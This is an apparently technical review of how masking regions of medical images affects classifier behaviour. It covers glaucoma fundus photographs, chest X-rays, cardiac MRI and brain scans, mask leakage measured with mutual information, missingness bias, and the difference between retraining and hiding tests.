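Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, covered the disc with a black circle and trained networks on the rest of the image. They used 13,551 photographs from a clinic in Leuven and trained a new network for each size of circle, so each network was tested on the same size of circle it was trained on. Each circle's size was a fixed share of the image width, so it didn't reveal the size of the disc.

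The AUC was 0.94 for whole images and 0.88 when a circle 30% as wide as the image was masked. It was still 0.87 with a circle 60% as wide, which hides the disc and a large area around it. On 1,200 photographs from another collection, the AUC fell from 0.87 for whole images to 0.80 with the largest circle.

Hemelings and colleagues think the networks detected thinning of the nerve fibre layer, which spreads across the retina from the disc. This is medically plausible. The review *Precision Medicine in Glaucoma* lists both this thinning and wasting of the tissue beside the disc among the signs doctors use. Doctors can see defects in the layer only after about half of it has gone, so a network might well detect them earlier. With the disc hidden, the networks' heat maps also concentrated on the areas where the layer is thickest and glaucoma most often does damage.

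The main alternative explanation is that the networks relied on age. None of the Leuven images from people under 20 showed glaucoma, compared with 82% of those from people aged 80 or over, and retinal photographs contain a lot of information about age. Hemelings and colleagues argue that the networks used age only to a limited degree, because they performed better than the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma would suggest. But a correlation can't be compared directly with an AUC. Ranking the images by the age groups they list would alone give an AUC of about 0.78, not far below 0.87. The second collection doesn't rule out age either, since glaucoma is more common in older people elsewhere too.

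A second task in the same study favours the nerve-fibre explanation. The networks also estimated the cup-to-disc ratio, which is how much of the disc its central hollow takes up. They explained 77% of the variation with the whole image and 37% when the largest circle covered the disc. Age has a correlation of only 0.29 with this ratio, so a straight-line prediction from age would explain about 8%. Something else around the disc must therefore carry information about the ratio. It could be the nerve fibres, although Hemelings and colleagues had no data on short-sightedness, which also changes this part of the retina.

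Sourget and colleagues got a very different result. Their glaucoma networks had an AUC of 0.58 with the disc hidden, and 0.44 when a box also hid the area right around it. But they had just 1,345 photographs, and even their whole-image networks reached only 0.68. A network that detects glaucoma poorly with the disc visible is unlikely to find fainter signs elsewhere, so this is weak evidence that no such signs exist.

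### Outlines that are too narrow

Penalties on attention outside the region run into the same problem if the region is too small. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested several of them, including their own, ActDiff. It compares each image with a copy in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled:

loss = classification error + λ · ‖h(x) − h(x_shuffled)‖

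Here h is the network's internal representation, so the penalty grows if shuffling the background changes it. Methods like this helped when the training data contained a confounder that changed in the test data. However, on medical images, a network's performance on new data was not strongly linked to how well its heat maps matched the experts' region. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor performance may not always be in a specific part of the image.

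In *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022) tried ActDiff and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues on pneumothorax, using outlines of the collapsed area. They tested the networks on four sets of 4,607 X-rays that differed from the training data in hospital, patient age or both. On average, ActDiff did 6.85 points worse than ordinary training, and the gradient penalty did 1.53 points worse (1.3 when calculated from the paper's scores for the four sets).

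Parmar and colleagues used recordings of where an expert looked while labelling the X-rays to find out what the outlines left out. The gaze covered most of the lungs, especially the tops, and a radiologist confirmed that the outer part of the lungs matters most. They therefore drew new masks of the whole lung periphery. The table gives the average AUC over the four new test sets, calculated from their results. The smaller set had 1,170 images for training and validation, and the larger one had 8,540.

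| Method and mask | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| ActDiff, pneumothorax outline | 0.696 | 0.775 |
| ActDiff, lung periphery | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| Gradient penalty, pneumothorax outline | 0.751 | 0.774 |
| Gradient penalty, lung periphery | 0.761 | 0.787 |

With little data, the wider mask only brought the guided methods back to about the level of ordinary training. With more data, they beat ordinary training by an average of 1.35 points. The choice of region mattered as well as its size. In the smaller dataset, simply enlarging the outlines for ActDiff recovered only about a third as much as the periphery masks did.

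On the larger set, narrow outlines did about as well as ordinary training, so much of the original drop in performance may have come from having too few images. This also weakens the claim that narrow outlines discard useful evidence. And the lung periphery counts as background only if the outline is very tight. These results support drawing a better mask more than keeping the whole image.

Later methods allow networks to make some use of the background. *Learning To Focus* (2026) compares the total attention inside and outside the relevant anatomy, and aims only to keep the background from dominating. *BackSplit* (2025), which outlines lesions rather than diagnosing them, divides the background into named structures and trains the network to outline those too, so that it can learn how a lesion relates to the organs around it.

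### Heart scans and the opposite danger

In *Reducing Contextual Bias in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging Deep Learning*, Nakashima, Salem and colleagues (2023) found signs that the tissue around the heart can mislead a network. They had 1,742 MRI scans from the Cleveland Clinic, showing four types of heart muscle disease, and 150 scans from Dijon with a partly different set of diagnoses. The last column of the table is for networks trained on the Cleveland scans and then applied to the Dijon ones.

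| Training images | Cleveland | Dijon | Cleveland, then Dijon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scan | 0.833 | 0.838 | 0.850 |
| Heart only | 0.806 | 0.990 | 0.884 |
| Background only | 0.784 | 0.746 | 0.773 |
| Heart with random backgrounds | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.884 |

The whole scan gave the best AUC at Cleveland, but the heart alone did better on the Dijon scans. That is what we would expect if the background held shortcuts specific to Cleveland. The evidence is weak, though, because the Dijon test set had about 45 scans and the margins of error in the last column are over 0.1. The heart-only network's large lead when trained at Dijon can also be explained without shortcuts. With about 105 training scans, a network can easily fit irrelevant detail, and blanking the background removes some of it.

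The background-only score of 0.784 at Cleveland is also less striking than it looks, because Nakashima and colleagues pooled the four diseases into one AUC and nearly half the patients had the same disease. A model that ignored the scan and ranked the diseases by how common they are would score about 0.67, which is the baseline for comparison.

Some of the background signal may be a real sign of disease. One of the four diseases, amyloidosis, deposits misshapen proteins throughout the body, and Nakashima and colleagues warn that forcing a network to look only at the heart could do harm in such cases. Their best networks kept the background and were first trained, without labels, to match altered copies of the same scan. The best one reached an AUC of 0.875 at Cleveland and 0.978 on the Dijon scans.

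### Predicting from the object and the scene separately

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, try to avoid choosing between the object and its background. A detector proposes boxes that might contain an object and gives each an "objectness" score, w. A classifier labels each cropped box with some confidence, p, and the method selects the crop with the highest w · p. It then compares this crop with the whole image:

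use the crop's label if w_crop · p_crop > w_max · p_whole; otherwise use the whole image's label

Here w_max is the highest objectness score in the image. If there is only one box, the w's cancel and the method uses the more confident prediction. In one example, the model labels a cropped car as a plug with 46% confidence and the whole picture as a car with 80%, so including the context corrects the error. In another, it correctly labels a cropped apple with 99% confidence but labels the whole picture as a tennis ball with 89%.

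The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the fungi and dogs, the crop classifier had also trained on crops.

| Test images | Whole image | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday photographs) | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Hard ImageNet (background strongly linked to label) | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-A (chosen because classifiers fail on them) | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
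| Fungi | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Spawrious dogs | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 88.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 |

Combining the predictions from the crop and the whole image usually gives accuracy close to the better of the two. It also avoids the losses from cropping alone, which lowered the vision-language model SigLIP2's score on ImageNet by five points. But some of the gain comes simply from combining two predictions. An earlier version of the work, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024), combined two whole-image classifiers and reached 48.5% on the fungi, slightly more than the 48.3% from a crop and a whole image. It also reported that the method doubled the accuracy of another model, BioCLIP, on fungi from 19% to 38%, but in the 2025 version accuracy rises only from 18.6% to 18.8%.

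Trusting the more confident prediction can fail because a model that relies on a shortcut can be very confident. On the dog images, adding the whole image lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 83.0%. The tests didn't include medical images, but a pneumothorax model that had learned to find drains would probably cause the same problem.

Another option is to remove the background pixels and supply the context as a separate input. In the earlier version, giving the crop classifier the fungus's habitat raised its accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2%. A hospital could give a model the X-ray view directly, though the model could still misuse it as a sign of severe illness.

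### Telling signal from shortcut

One argument for removing backgrounds is that losing a real sign usually lowers accuracy by a few points, while a shortcut can make a model worse than guessing. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, support this with pneumothorax X-rays. In tests where chest drains mislead the model, the AUC was 0.46 after training on yes-or-no labels, 0.72 after training to draw a box around the pneumothorax, and 0.82 after training to outline it. A drain anywhere in the image can predict a whole-image label, but when each pixel has its own label, most of the drain lies on pixels labelled as normal. Training on outlines therefore reduces the harm from the shortcut while keeping the background, though each outline takes about 100 clicks, compared with one for a yes-or-no label.

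Outlines helped much less in the experiments of Parmar and colleagues, possibly because of the choice of test images. Doctors at every hospital treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that relies on drains can still do well at a new hospital. This may partly explain why ordinary training did well there. Testing on data from new sites can reveal reliance on a local marker, but not on a shortcut that works everywhere, such as a drain or the patient's age.

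Testing at new sites can still show whether the rest of the background is useful. The chest X-ray networks that Sourget and colleagues trained with the lungs hidden had AUCs of at least 0.74 on similar images from the same collection, but only 0.51 to 0.63 on X-rays from the NIH. Much of what they had learned was probably specific to the original collection. Yet networks trained on whole images did best on the NIH X-rays for four of the six conditions. For an enlarged heart, their AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for networks trained on the lungs alone. All the networks were tested on whole NIH images, which put those trained on masked images at a disadvantage.

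Clinical plausibility helps sort the remaining signals if the question is how each one is causally related to the disease. Sourget and colleagues found that a network used pacemakers to detect enlarged hearts. A doctor can see why the two go together, but a pacemaker doesn't show that the heart is enlarged. Nerve fibre damage, by contrast, is part of glaucoma. An unfamiliar signal is harder to judge because it could be a scanner artefact or a sign of disease that nobody has noticed before.

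Changing one thing in the background at a time can test a specific explanation. Swapping one hospital's marker for another's shows whether a model uses the marker, whereas swapping the whole background also removes any signs of disease there. For glaucoma, one could compare patients of the same age, or hide only the areas where the nerve fibre layer is thickest. If hiding those areas lowered accuracy no more than hiding an equal area elsewhere, the nerve fibre explanation would look much weaker.

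## Whether masks and fills give away the label

Hiding part of an image adds an edge and a fill, either of which can be related to the diagnosis. For example, automatic lung outlines tend to be too small in severe pneumonia. If a hospital blacks out everything outside them, a network can learn to predict pneumonia from the small outline without learning anything about the tissue. *Mask leakage* is information about the label carried by the shape, size or position of the mask.

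### Measuring the leak

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* how mask leakage distorts tests that hide part of an image. They used mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the average number of bits that A reveals about B. If half the patients are ill, an image that settles the diagnosis carries 1 bit of information about it, and an image that reveals nothing about it carries 0. A vertical bar means "given", so I(A;B|M) is the information A adds about B once M is known.

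Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the edited image. Then

I(x′;C) = I(x′;C|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

- I(x′;C) is everything the edited image reveals about the label. It limits how accurate a network trained on edited images can be.
- I(x′;C|M) is what the edited image adds once the mask is known. Rong and colleagues call this the feature information, and it is what the experimenter wants to measure.
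- I(C;M) is the mask information, which is what the mask reveals by itself.
- I(C;M|x′) is what the mask would add for someone who already has the edited image. They call it the mitigator. It is zero if the mask is plainly visible in the image, and it grows as the fill hides the mask better.

The formula follows from counting the same information in two orders. Counting the mask first and then the image gives I(C;M) + I(x′;C|M). Counting the image first and then the mask gives I(x′;C) + I(C;M|x′). The two sums are therefore equal, and rearranging them gives the formula.

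For example, suppose half the patients are ill, and the mask is large for 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. Calling everyone with a large mask ill and everyone else healthy is right 80% of the time. Without the mask, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. With it, the uncertainty is −0.8·log₂0.8 − 0.2·log₂0.2 = 0.72 bits, so the mask's size provides 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis.

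Suppose the visible tissue is useless for the diagnosis, so the feature information is zero. The table shows how well a network could still do with each of three fills.

| Fill | Mask size judged correctly | Mask information | Mitigator | Information in the edited image | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 80% |
| Imperfect inpainting | 75% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 65% |
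| Perfect inpainting | 50% (guessing) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 50% |

The mask information is the same in every row. Only the network's access to it changes.

The number of bits a mask carries about the label limits how accurately the label can be predicted from the mask, but doesn't determine the exact accuracy. With two equally common classes, 0.28 bits could mean a best accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 80%. The lower figure would apply if the mask revealed the diagnosis for 28% of patients and was uninformative for the rest.

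Rong and colleagues studied heat maps, which rank pixels by their importance to a classifier. A common way to test a heat map is to remove the highest-ranked pixels, retrain the classifier on what remains and see how far its accuracy falls. Leakage can make this test fail. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that an accurate heat map ranks highest leaves a hole exactly where the object was, and the retrained classifier can get the answer from the hole's position.

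In one experiment, a network trained only on the masks for small photographs in ten classes reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. This is an extreme case because the masks came from the heat maps of a trained classifier and could trace an object in fine detail, whereas the outline of a lung has much less to do with most diagnoses.

The fill had a large effect on the results. When the team replaced the missing pixels with the average colour, a small network could tell almost perfectly which pixels were fake. They then tried a fill that is harder to detect, in which each missing pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours:

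missing pixel = 1/6 · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

A missing pixel's neighbours may be missing too, so the program solves the equations for all the missing ones together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages.

The highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels can be removed first, and a good heat map should score well either way. When the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of eight heat-map methods (a rank correlation of −0.01), so the choice of order largely determined which method appeared to be best. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61.

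A mask computed from the image alone can't contain information about the patient that the image lacked, but masking can make a faint, hard-to-learn pattern obvious. Masking can also add new information if the person who drew the mask knew the diagnosis, or if a team edited the images of only one class.

### The outline of the brain

Skull stripping, the routine step that removes everything except the brain from a scan, is a form of masking. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using 990 MRI scans per class. Accuracy was about 71% on whole heads and 82% on stripped scans. The researchers then reduced each stripped scan to pure black and white, using the same brightness threshold for all. This removed nearly all the tissue's texture, but accuracy was still 82%.

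One could object that a network that recognised a shrunken brain from its outline would be using a real symptom of Alzheimer's disease. The disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume, especially that of the hippocampus, to help diagnose it.

The black-and-white scans probably support this objection to some extent, because they contain more than the mask. The fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, which widen as the brain shrinks, are dark on this type of scan, so they would still be visible after thresholding. Testing what the outline alone reveals would require filling it with solid white and training on that.

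The rise from 71% to 82% is also ambiguous. Stripping may have made the shrinkage, which was already visible in the whole-head scans, easier to find. It may also have helped by removing the skull and scalp, which differ between people for reasons unrelated to the disease. The black-and-white scans are more informative because they had the same outlines as the stripped ones. They show that a network can reach this accuracy with hardly any information about texture.

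Even if the shrinkage is real, the network receives only the stripping program's estimate of the brain's edge, and the program may make different mistakes on a shrunken brain surrounded by more fluid. Those mistakes would predict the diagnosis only as long as the hospital used the same program. Stripping the test scans with a different program would show how much accuracy depends on them. If accuracy stayed the same, the shrinkage would be the better explanation.

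Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that networks also use brain shape when classifying scans from different databases. Shape has no clinical relevance there, so the objection about shrinkage doesn't apply. They blame the usual way of aligning scans, which moves, rotates and stretches each brain as a whole and so leaves most differences in shape intact. They report that deformable registration, which also warps each scan locally until the edges of all the brains line up, removed the effect.

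Alignment may not always be enough. The Alzheimer's researchers had already used a non-linear alignment, which also allows local warping, but their networks still did well on black-and-white scans. Alignment methods differ in how closely they match the outer edge, which might explain why the results differ. For Alzheimer's disease, though, a perfect match would remove some of the real shrinkage along with the leak.

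### Slightly enlarging the optic disc

A more direct test is to change the masks but keep the same patients. Sourget and colleagues did this with their glaucoma networks, using the optic disc as the region of interest. Unlike the cup-to-disc ratio, the size of the disc isn't itself a sign of glaucoma.

The team took networks already trained on images showing only the disc, with everything else black. They enlarged the masks in the test images of only one class, so that those images showed a little more of the eye. The AUC had been 0.78 on ordinary disc-only images. It rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, meaning that the networks ranked every glaucoma image above every healthy one, and it stayed at 1.0 for all the larger masks.

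A small change to the mask therefore outweighed all the medical differences between the patients. But this doesn't prove that the networks got their original 0.78 from disc size, because the experimenters had created a perfect link between mask size and diagnosis that the original images lacked. Enlarging an exact mask also reveals a ring of retina that was absent from these networks' training images, and the ring may have affected their predictions instead of the size.

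Another of the team's results is weak evidence against size as the main explanation. Networks trained on a box around the disc reached an AUC of only 0.64, although the box also grows with the disc. The exact outline might have helped through its shape, or the extra retina in the box might have worsened the network's performance. The dataset was also small, so chance could account for part of the gap.

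The networks trained with the disc blacked out were also sensitive to the mask. When the team enlarged the black area in glaucoma images only, the AUC rose, and it began to fall only once the area became very large. These networks evidently associated a larger black area with glaucoma.

Such a bias could come from the doctors who labelled the images. Sourget and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are more likely to misjudge small discs as healthy and large discs as diseased. A network trained on doctors' labels could learn this mistake without any masking, and an exact mask would make disc size easier to detect. Disc size also differs between populations, so the errors would affect some groups of patients more than others.

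### Black areas as false evidence

A fill can mislead a network even when the fill is unrelated to the label. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied a standard convolutional network trained to sort photographs into a thousand classes. When they blacked out randomly chosen squares covering half of each photograph, the network's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph with black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network was responding to the fill. Jain and colleagues call this *missingness bias*.

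With a quarter of the image blacked out, the network's answers already had little to do with the photograph. They also changed quickly when the team removed the least important squares first, so the loss of useful content can't be the main explanation.

This makes it hard to study a trained network by hiding parts of its input. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a popular method that hides different parts of an image and uses the changes in the prediction to estimate which parts matter. They ran it with eight fill colours. For the convolutional network, the lists of important parts from two different colours overlapped little more than random lists would. Hiding the parts LIME picked also changed the network's predictions no faster than hiding random parts.

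Missingness bias is harder to notice in a medical classifier with two classes. Labelling a masked photo of a dog "crossword puzzle" is an obvious error, but "healthy" is a plausible label for any X-ray. If every image has the same black area, the fill may shift all the scores by a similar amount, so the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, might hardly change. If the black area is larger in sick patients, the same bias will change the ranking.

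Jain and colleagues greatly reduced missingness bias by retraining the convolutional network on images with a random half of the squares blacked out, which made its answers much more stable. Because they chose the squares at random, the masks carried no information about the label. A network that trains on lung masks also gets used to black areas, but those masks may carry such information, so training that reduces missingness bias can also let the network learn to predict the label from the masks.

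### Dropping patches instead of filling them

Aniraj and colleagues avoided using a fill by blocking a vision transformer's attention to background patches. A simpler method is to leave those patches out of the input. The transformer represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, which includes the patch's position, and it can process any number of tokens. A convolutional network can't leave patches out because it needs a complete grid of pixels.

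When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens in this way, most of the transformer's predictions stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing. When a prediction did change, the new label was usually related to the old one, such as sea slug instead of flatworm. The transformer needed no retraining, and LIME's results no longer depended on the choice of fill colour because dropping tokens doesn't require one.

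Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, turned token dropping into a test for background shortcuts. They divide an image into 196 patches, drop one patch at a time and measure the change in the network's confidence in the correct label:

influence of patch k = confidence with all patches − confidence without patch k

They then divide the largest influence outside a box around the object by the largest influence inside the box. A result above 1 means the most influential patch is in the background.

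The team compared three transformers with the same architecture on 26,317 everyday photographs that all three classified correctly. The ratio averaged 0.64 for a network trained on labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 for two networks first trained without labels. The training method therefore affected how much the networks used the background. High ratios also helped the team find photographs in which a network was relying on a watermark. In a small set of mammograms, the team found networks that relied on areas outside the breast, such as fat on the chest wall.

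A high ratio doesn't always mean that the network is using a shortcut. Some of the highest averages were for ping-pong balls and ice hockey pucks, which may fill only one patch. A network that relies on the table or the rink may be using sensible context. Kang and colleagues accept that their ratio measures reliance on anything outside the box, not only on shortcuts.

Dropping a single patch can also miss a shortcut that covers several. A chest drain crosses many patches, so a network that depends on the drain could still recognise it after losing any one of them, and each patch would appear unimportant. Dropping all the patches that contain the drain would be a better test, but somebody would have to find the drain first.

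Token dropping only partly prevents mask leakage. It removes the fill, but the remaining tokens still carry their positions, so the missing positions reveal the mask. A transformer trained only on lung patches could learn to predict pneumonia when there are fewer patches. In the formula, the mask information is unchanged and the mitigator is close to zero, as with a black fill.

### Generators that copy the fill

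A generator can learn a shortcut of its own, even though inpainting should hide the mask. In *PCaPaint*, Lippenszky, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this with a diffusion model meant to paint artificial prostate tumours into MRI scans, as extra training data for programs that detect real ones.

The model trains on scans with real tumours. It receives a noisy version of each scan and a second copy with the tumour replaced by a constant grey or black, and it has to estimate the noise. After 200,000 training steps, a model trained this way often reproduced the second copy, without a tumour.

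The mathematics shows why this is tempting. Let x₀ be the original scan, h the copy with the hole, m the mask (here 1 inside the tumour), f the fill and ε the noise. The model can estimate the noise by treating h as if it were the original:

estimated noise = (x_t − √ᾱ_t · h) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) = ε + √(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · m · (x₀ − f)

Outside the tumour, m is zero and the estimate is exact. The model makes errors only inside the tumour, which is a small part of the scan, so its total error is low even though it has learned nothing about tumours.

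Lippenszky and colleagues filled the hole with random noise instead. They proved that this raises the expected error of the shortcut by

κ · σ² · (average number of masked pixels)

where σ² is the variance of the noise fill and κ is the average of ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) over the noising steps. Copying the hole now means copying random speckle, which never matches the real tumour. The proof shows that the shortcut becomes more costly, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a better solution.

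The results suggest it often does. The team repainted the tumours in 172 test scans, each with three types of image, and compared the result with the real tumours. The table gives accuracy inside the tumour in decibels, where higher is better.

| Image type | Constant fill | Noise fill | Full PCaPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2-weighted | 12.4 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| Diffusion-weighted | 15.6 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
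| Diffusion map (ADC) | 15.8 | 18.3 | 22.3 |

Noise clearly helped with two of the three image types. For the third, diffusion-weighted images, the 95% intervals of the first two columns overlap. The full method also gives errors inside the tumour much more weight and compresses the image types separately, so only the middle column isolates the effect of the fill.

This experiment concerned tumours, but the same thing could happen to any generator that trains with a constant-filled copy as an extra input. If a hospital used one to paint out chest drains and it left faint flat patches where the drains were, the patches would mark the same patients as the drains did. RePaint avoids this failure because its network never receives a copy with a filled hole.

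### Prompts that name the diagnosis

Text prompts can leak the label more directly. MaskMedPaint, for instance, includes the diagnosis in the prompt when it repaints the background. If every malignant mole in the generator's training images appeared with a ruler, the word "malignant" may make the generator more likely to paint a ruler, which is the shortcut the edit was meant to remove.

Jin and colleagues found that their repainting left rulers in many of the malignant images, which fits this explanation. But the generator could instead have been reproducing what usually appears next to moles in its training images. Jin and colleagues didn't compare prompts with and without the diagnosis, though this would be easy to do. One could also pick the diagnosis in each prompt at random, so that any ruler it produced would be unrelated to the true label.

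Leaving out the diagnosis doesn't remove the risk completely, because the generator still receives the region of interest and may have learned which backgrounds usually go with a malignant mole. Describing the background, with the same set of descriptions for every class, gives more control. Yadav and colleagues did this for their birds.

### Checks for leakage

The simplest check is to train a classifier on the masks alone, which can be plain black-and-white shapes, and test it on patients who were not in the training set. If it does no better than guessing, the masks probably carry little usable information about the label. If it does almost as well as a classifier trained on the masked images, the tissue may be contributing very little.

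A model can score well on masks alone for a legitimate reason. An enlarged heart has a large outline, so a heart mask should predict that diagnosis. The score is a concern if it depends on the segmentation program's mistakes rather than the patient's anatomy. Careful hand-drawn masks for a few hundred patients would help to tell these apart, provided the people drawing them didn't know the diagnosis.

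Using the same mask for every image removes mask information because the mask never varies. The fixed-size circles that Hemelings and colleagues placed over the optic disc come close to this, although their position can still vary. A box fitted to each organ reveals the organ's size. A fixed shape has to be large enough for the largest organ, so it will include some background in most patients. If that is unacceptable, one can enlarge each mask by a random amount, drawn from the same distribution for both classes. This makes the size less informative but doesn't remove the leak.

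Both classes should also go through the same editing, which is why Nauta and colleagues suggest random painted areas. This includes less visible steps. If a diffusion model compresses the images it edits, images that need no repair should go through the same compression.

One can test the fill by training a small network to find the edited pixels, as Rong and colleagues did. If it can't find them, the fill hides the mask well from a network of that size, though a larger classifier might still detect traces. For repainted backgrounds, it also makes sense to cover the region of interest with a fixed shape and train a classifier on the new background alone. If the aim was to remove all information about the label, this classifier should do no better than guessing.

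Finally, one can repeat the experiment with a second fill. In the worked example above, accuracy would fall from 80% with a black fill to 65% with imperfect inpainting, although the patients and masks are the same. This drop suggests leakage, but it could also mean that the second fill has added misleading detail, so the comparison is most useful alongside the test on masks alone. If several very different fills give similar results, the fill is less likely to be responsible. The mask could still leak the label, since a network may be able to detect its edge with every fill.

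## What removing a region shows about what a model relies on

Two different experiments are called removal tests. In the first, researchers hide a region in every image and train a new model on what remains. If the new model can still make the diagnosis, the rest of the image must contain information about it. This *retraining test* shows what information is in the dataset, but a model trained on whole images might never use that information, for instance because the visible disease is easier to learn.

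In the second, researchers take a finished model that trained on whole images, hide the region from it and measure how much its output changes:

change = score on the whole image − score with the region hidden

The *hiding test* removes a region from an image and measures how the score of an already trained model changes, so it tests that model itself. The score can change because the edit removes content the model used, or because the edited image is unlike those the model trained on. The second effect, called missingness bias, can change the score a lot even if the region held nothing useful. The *retraining test*, which trains a new model on images with the region removed, largely avoids this problem, but the new model can learn from the shape of the mask.

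### Early tests on moles and COVID X-rays

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed information about the lesion from images of melanomas and benign lesions in three steps, and trained new networks at each step. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. Then they covered it with a black box, which hid the shape of its border. Finally they enlarged the smaller boxes to 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, which covers about 70% of the picture and hides the size of most lesions. They used 2,594 images from ISIC and 872 from a teaching atlas.

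Even the networks trained with the largest boxes exceeded the AUC of 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved in an earlier study. But the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, and the atlas contains unusually clear examples because it is meant for teaching. A standard checklist of visible features reaches an AUC of 0.917 on the atlas. Still, with the lesion hidden, a network should do no better than guessing unless the rest of the image carries information. The experiment doesn't show whether that information came from rulers and other artefacts or from real differences in the surrounding skin. The largest lesions also needed boxes above the minimum size, so the box itself revealed that they were large.

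In the first months of the COVID pandemic, several teams reported detecting COVID from X-rays with over 90% accuracy. Most took their COVID X-rays from one public collection and their other X-rays from elsewhere. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) suspected that such networks could be recognising the collection. They put a black square over the centre of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to tell which of four collections an image came from. It could distinguish any two collections with an AUC of at least 0.92. Evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions made little difference.

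Maguolo and Nanni then trained networks to separate COVID X-rays from the rest, again with the lungs hidden, but took the non-COVID test images from a collection left out of training. The AUC was 0.68 for one left-out collection, 0.62 for another and about 0.4 for the third, which contains only X-rays of children. The networks had apparently learned to recognize the non-COVID collections used in training, and they labelled nearly everything else as COVID. Such a detector would score very well on the usual test but be useless in a hospital. The experiment showed that a high score on that test is weak evidence that a network can detect COVID. However, Maguolo and Nanni didn't examine any of the published detectors, and some of those may have used the lungs.

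### Five maskings, crossed

Sourget and colleagues ran both a retraining test and a hiding test on the same X-rays. They tested each network on the kind of image it was trained on for the retraining test, and showed the four masked versions to the network trained on whole images for the hiding test.

The X-rays came from PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 images. The team dropped side views and images with unsuitable labels or no reliable lung mask, which left 93,203. They took a network trained to classify everyday photographs and retrained only its last layers, repeating this five times for each version of the images.

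In the retraining tests for fluid around the lungs, even the networks given only images with the lungs removed had an AUC of at least 0.85. The team's simple classifier based on birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.72. The area outside the lungs therefore holds a good deal of information about this diagnosis, more than those three facts provide.

In the hiding tests, the whole-image network scored 0.86 with the lungs blacked out, 0.47 with everything outside the lungs' exact outline blacked out, and 0.91 with everything outside a box around the lungs blacked out. The first two scores suggest that the network ignored the lungs and relied on their surroundings, but the third complicates this because it shows that a black border alone doesn't stop the network from working. Either the irregular outline disrupts it, or it needs something inside the box but outside the outline. For this condition,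 that could well be the fluid itself, which collects between the lung and the chest wall.

The team also enlarged the exact masks step by step. On lung-only images, the whole-image network came close to its normal scores once the dilation setting reached 50 (in one example, a setting of about 300 filled the whole picture). On images with the lungs hidden, its scores for most conditions dropped most sharply at a setting of 100 or more, when little of the picture was left. Evidence just outside the lung outline would explain the first result but not the second, so the network could evidently also use areas well away from the lungs.

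The network's internal features give some support to the idea that the exact cut-outs were too unlike the images it was trained on. The average similarity between the features of an edited X-ray and those of the original (maximum 1) was 0.90 with the lungs hidden, 0.89 with only the box visible and 0.76 with only the exact lungs visible, which also had the lowest score. But the eye photographs don't fit this pattern. Hiding the optic disc left the features almost unchanged (0.97), while showing only the disc changed them a lot (0.69), even though the disc holds the evidence for glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues suggest that the similarity may mostly reflect how many pixels two images share.

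In the retraining tests on eye images, the glaucoma networks did best with only the optic disc visible and worst with it hidden. This is roughly the pattern expected of networks without a shortcut, so these results alone would have given no reason to suspect one.

### A doctor's attempt and two outside collections

Sourget and colleagues gave 75 of the masked X-rays, three for each combination of condition and masking, to a radiology resident with five years of experience to find out whether they still showed anything a doctor could recognise. The images with the lungs hidden contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images where the mask followed the exact outline of the lungs, and one was an enlarged heart.

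This result suggests that the networks used something other than the signs doctors look for. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the networks had been retrained on tens of thousands of labelled X-rays without lungs, while the resident in effect took a hiding test after practising on ten images. A doctor who had studied a few hundred labelled examples might do better. The team also picked images for which the network gave high, middling and low scores, so they weren't a typical sample. And the resident found even some complete X-rays hard to judge without knowing which way the beam had passed through the patient.

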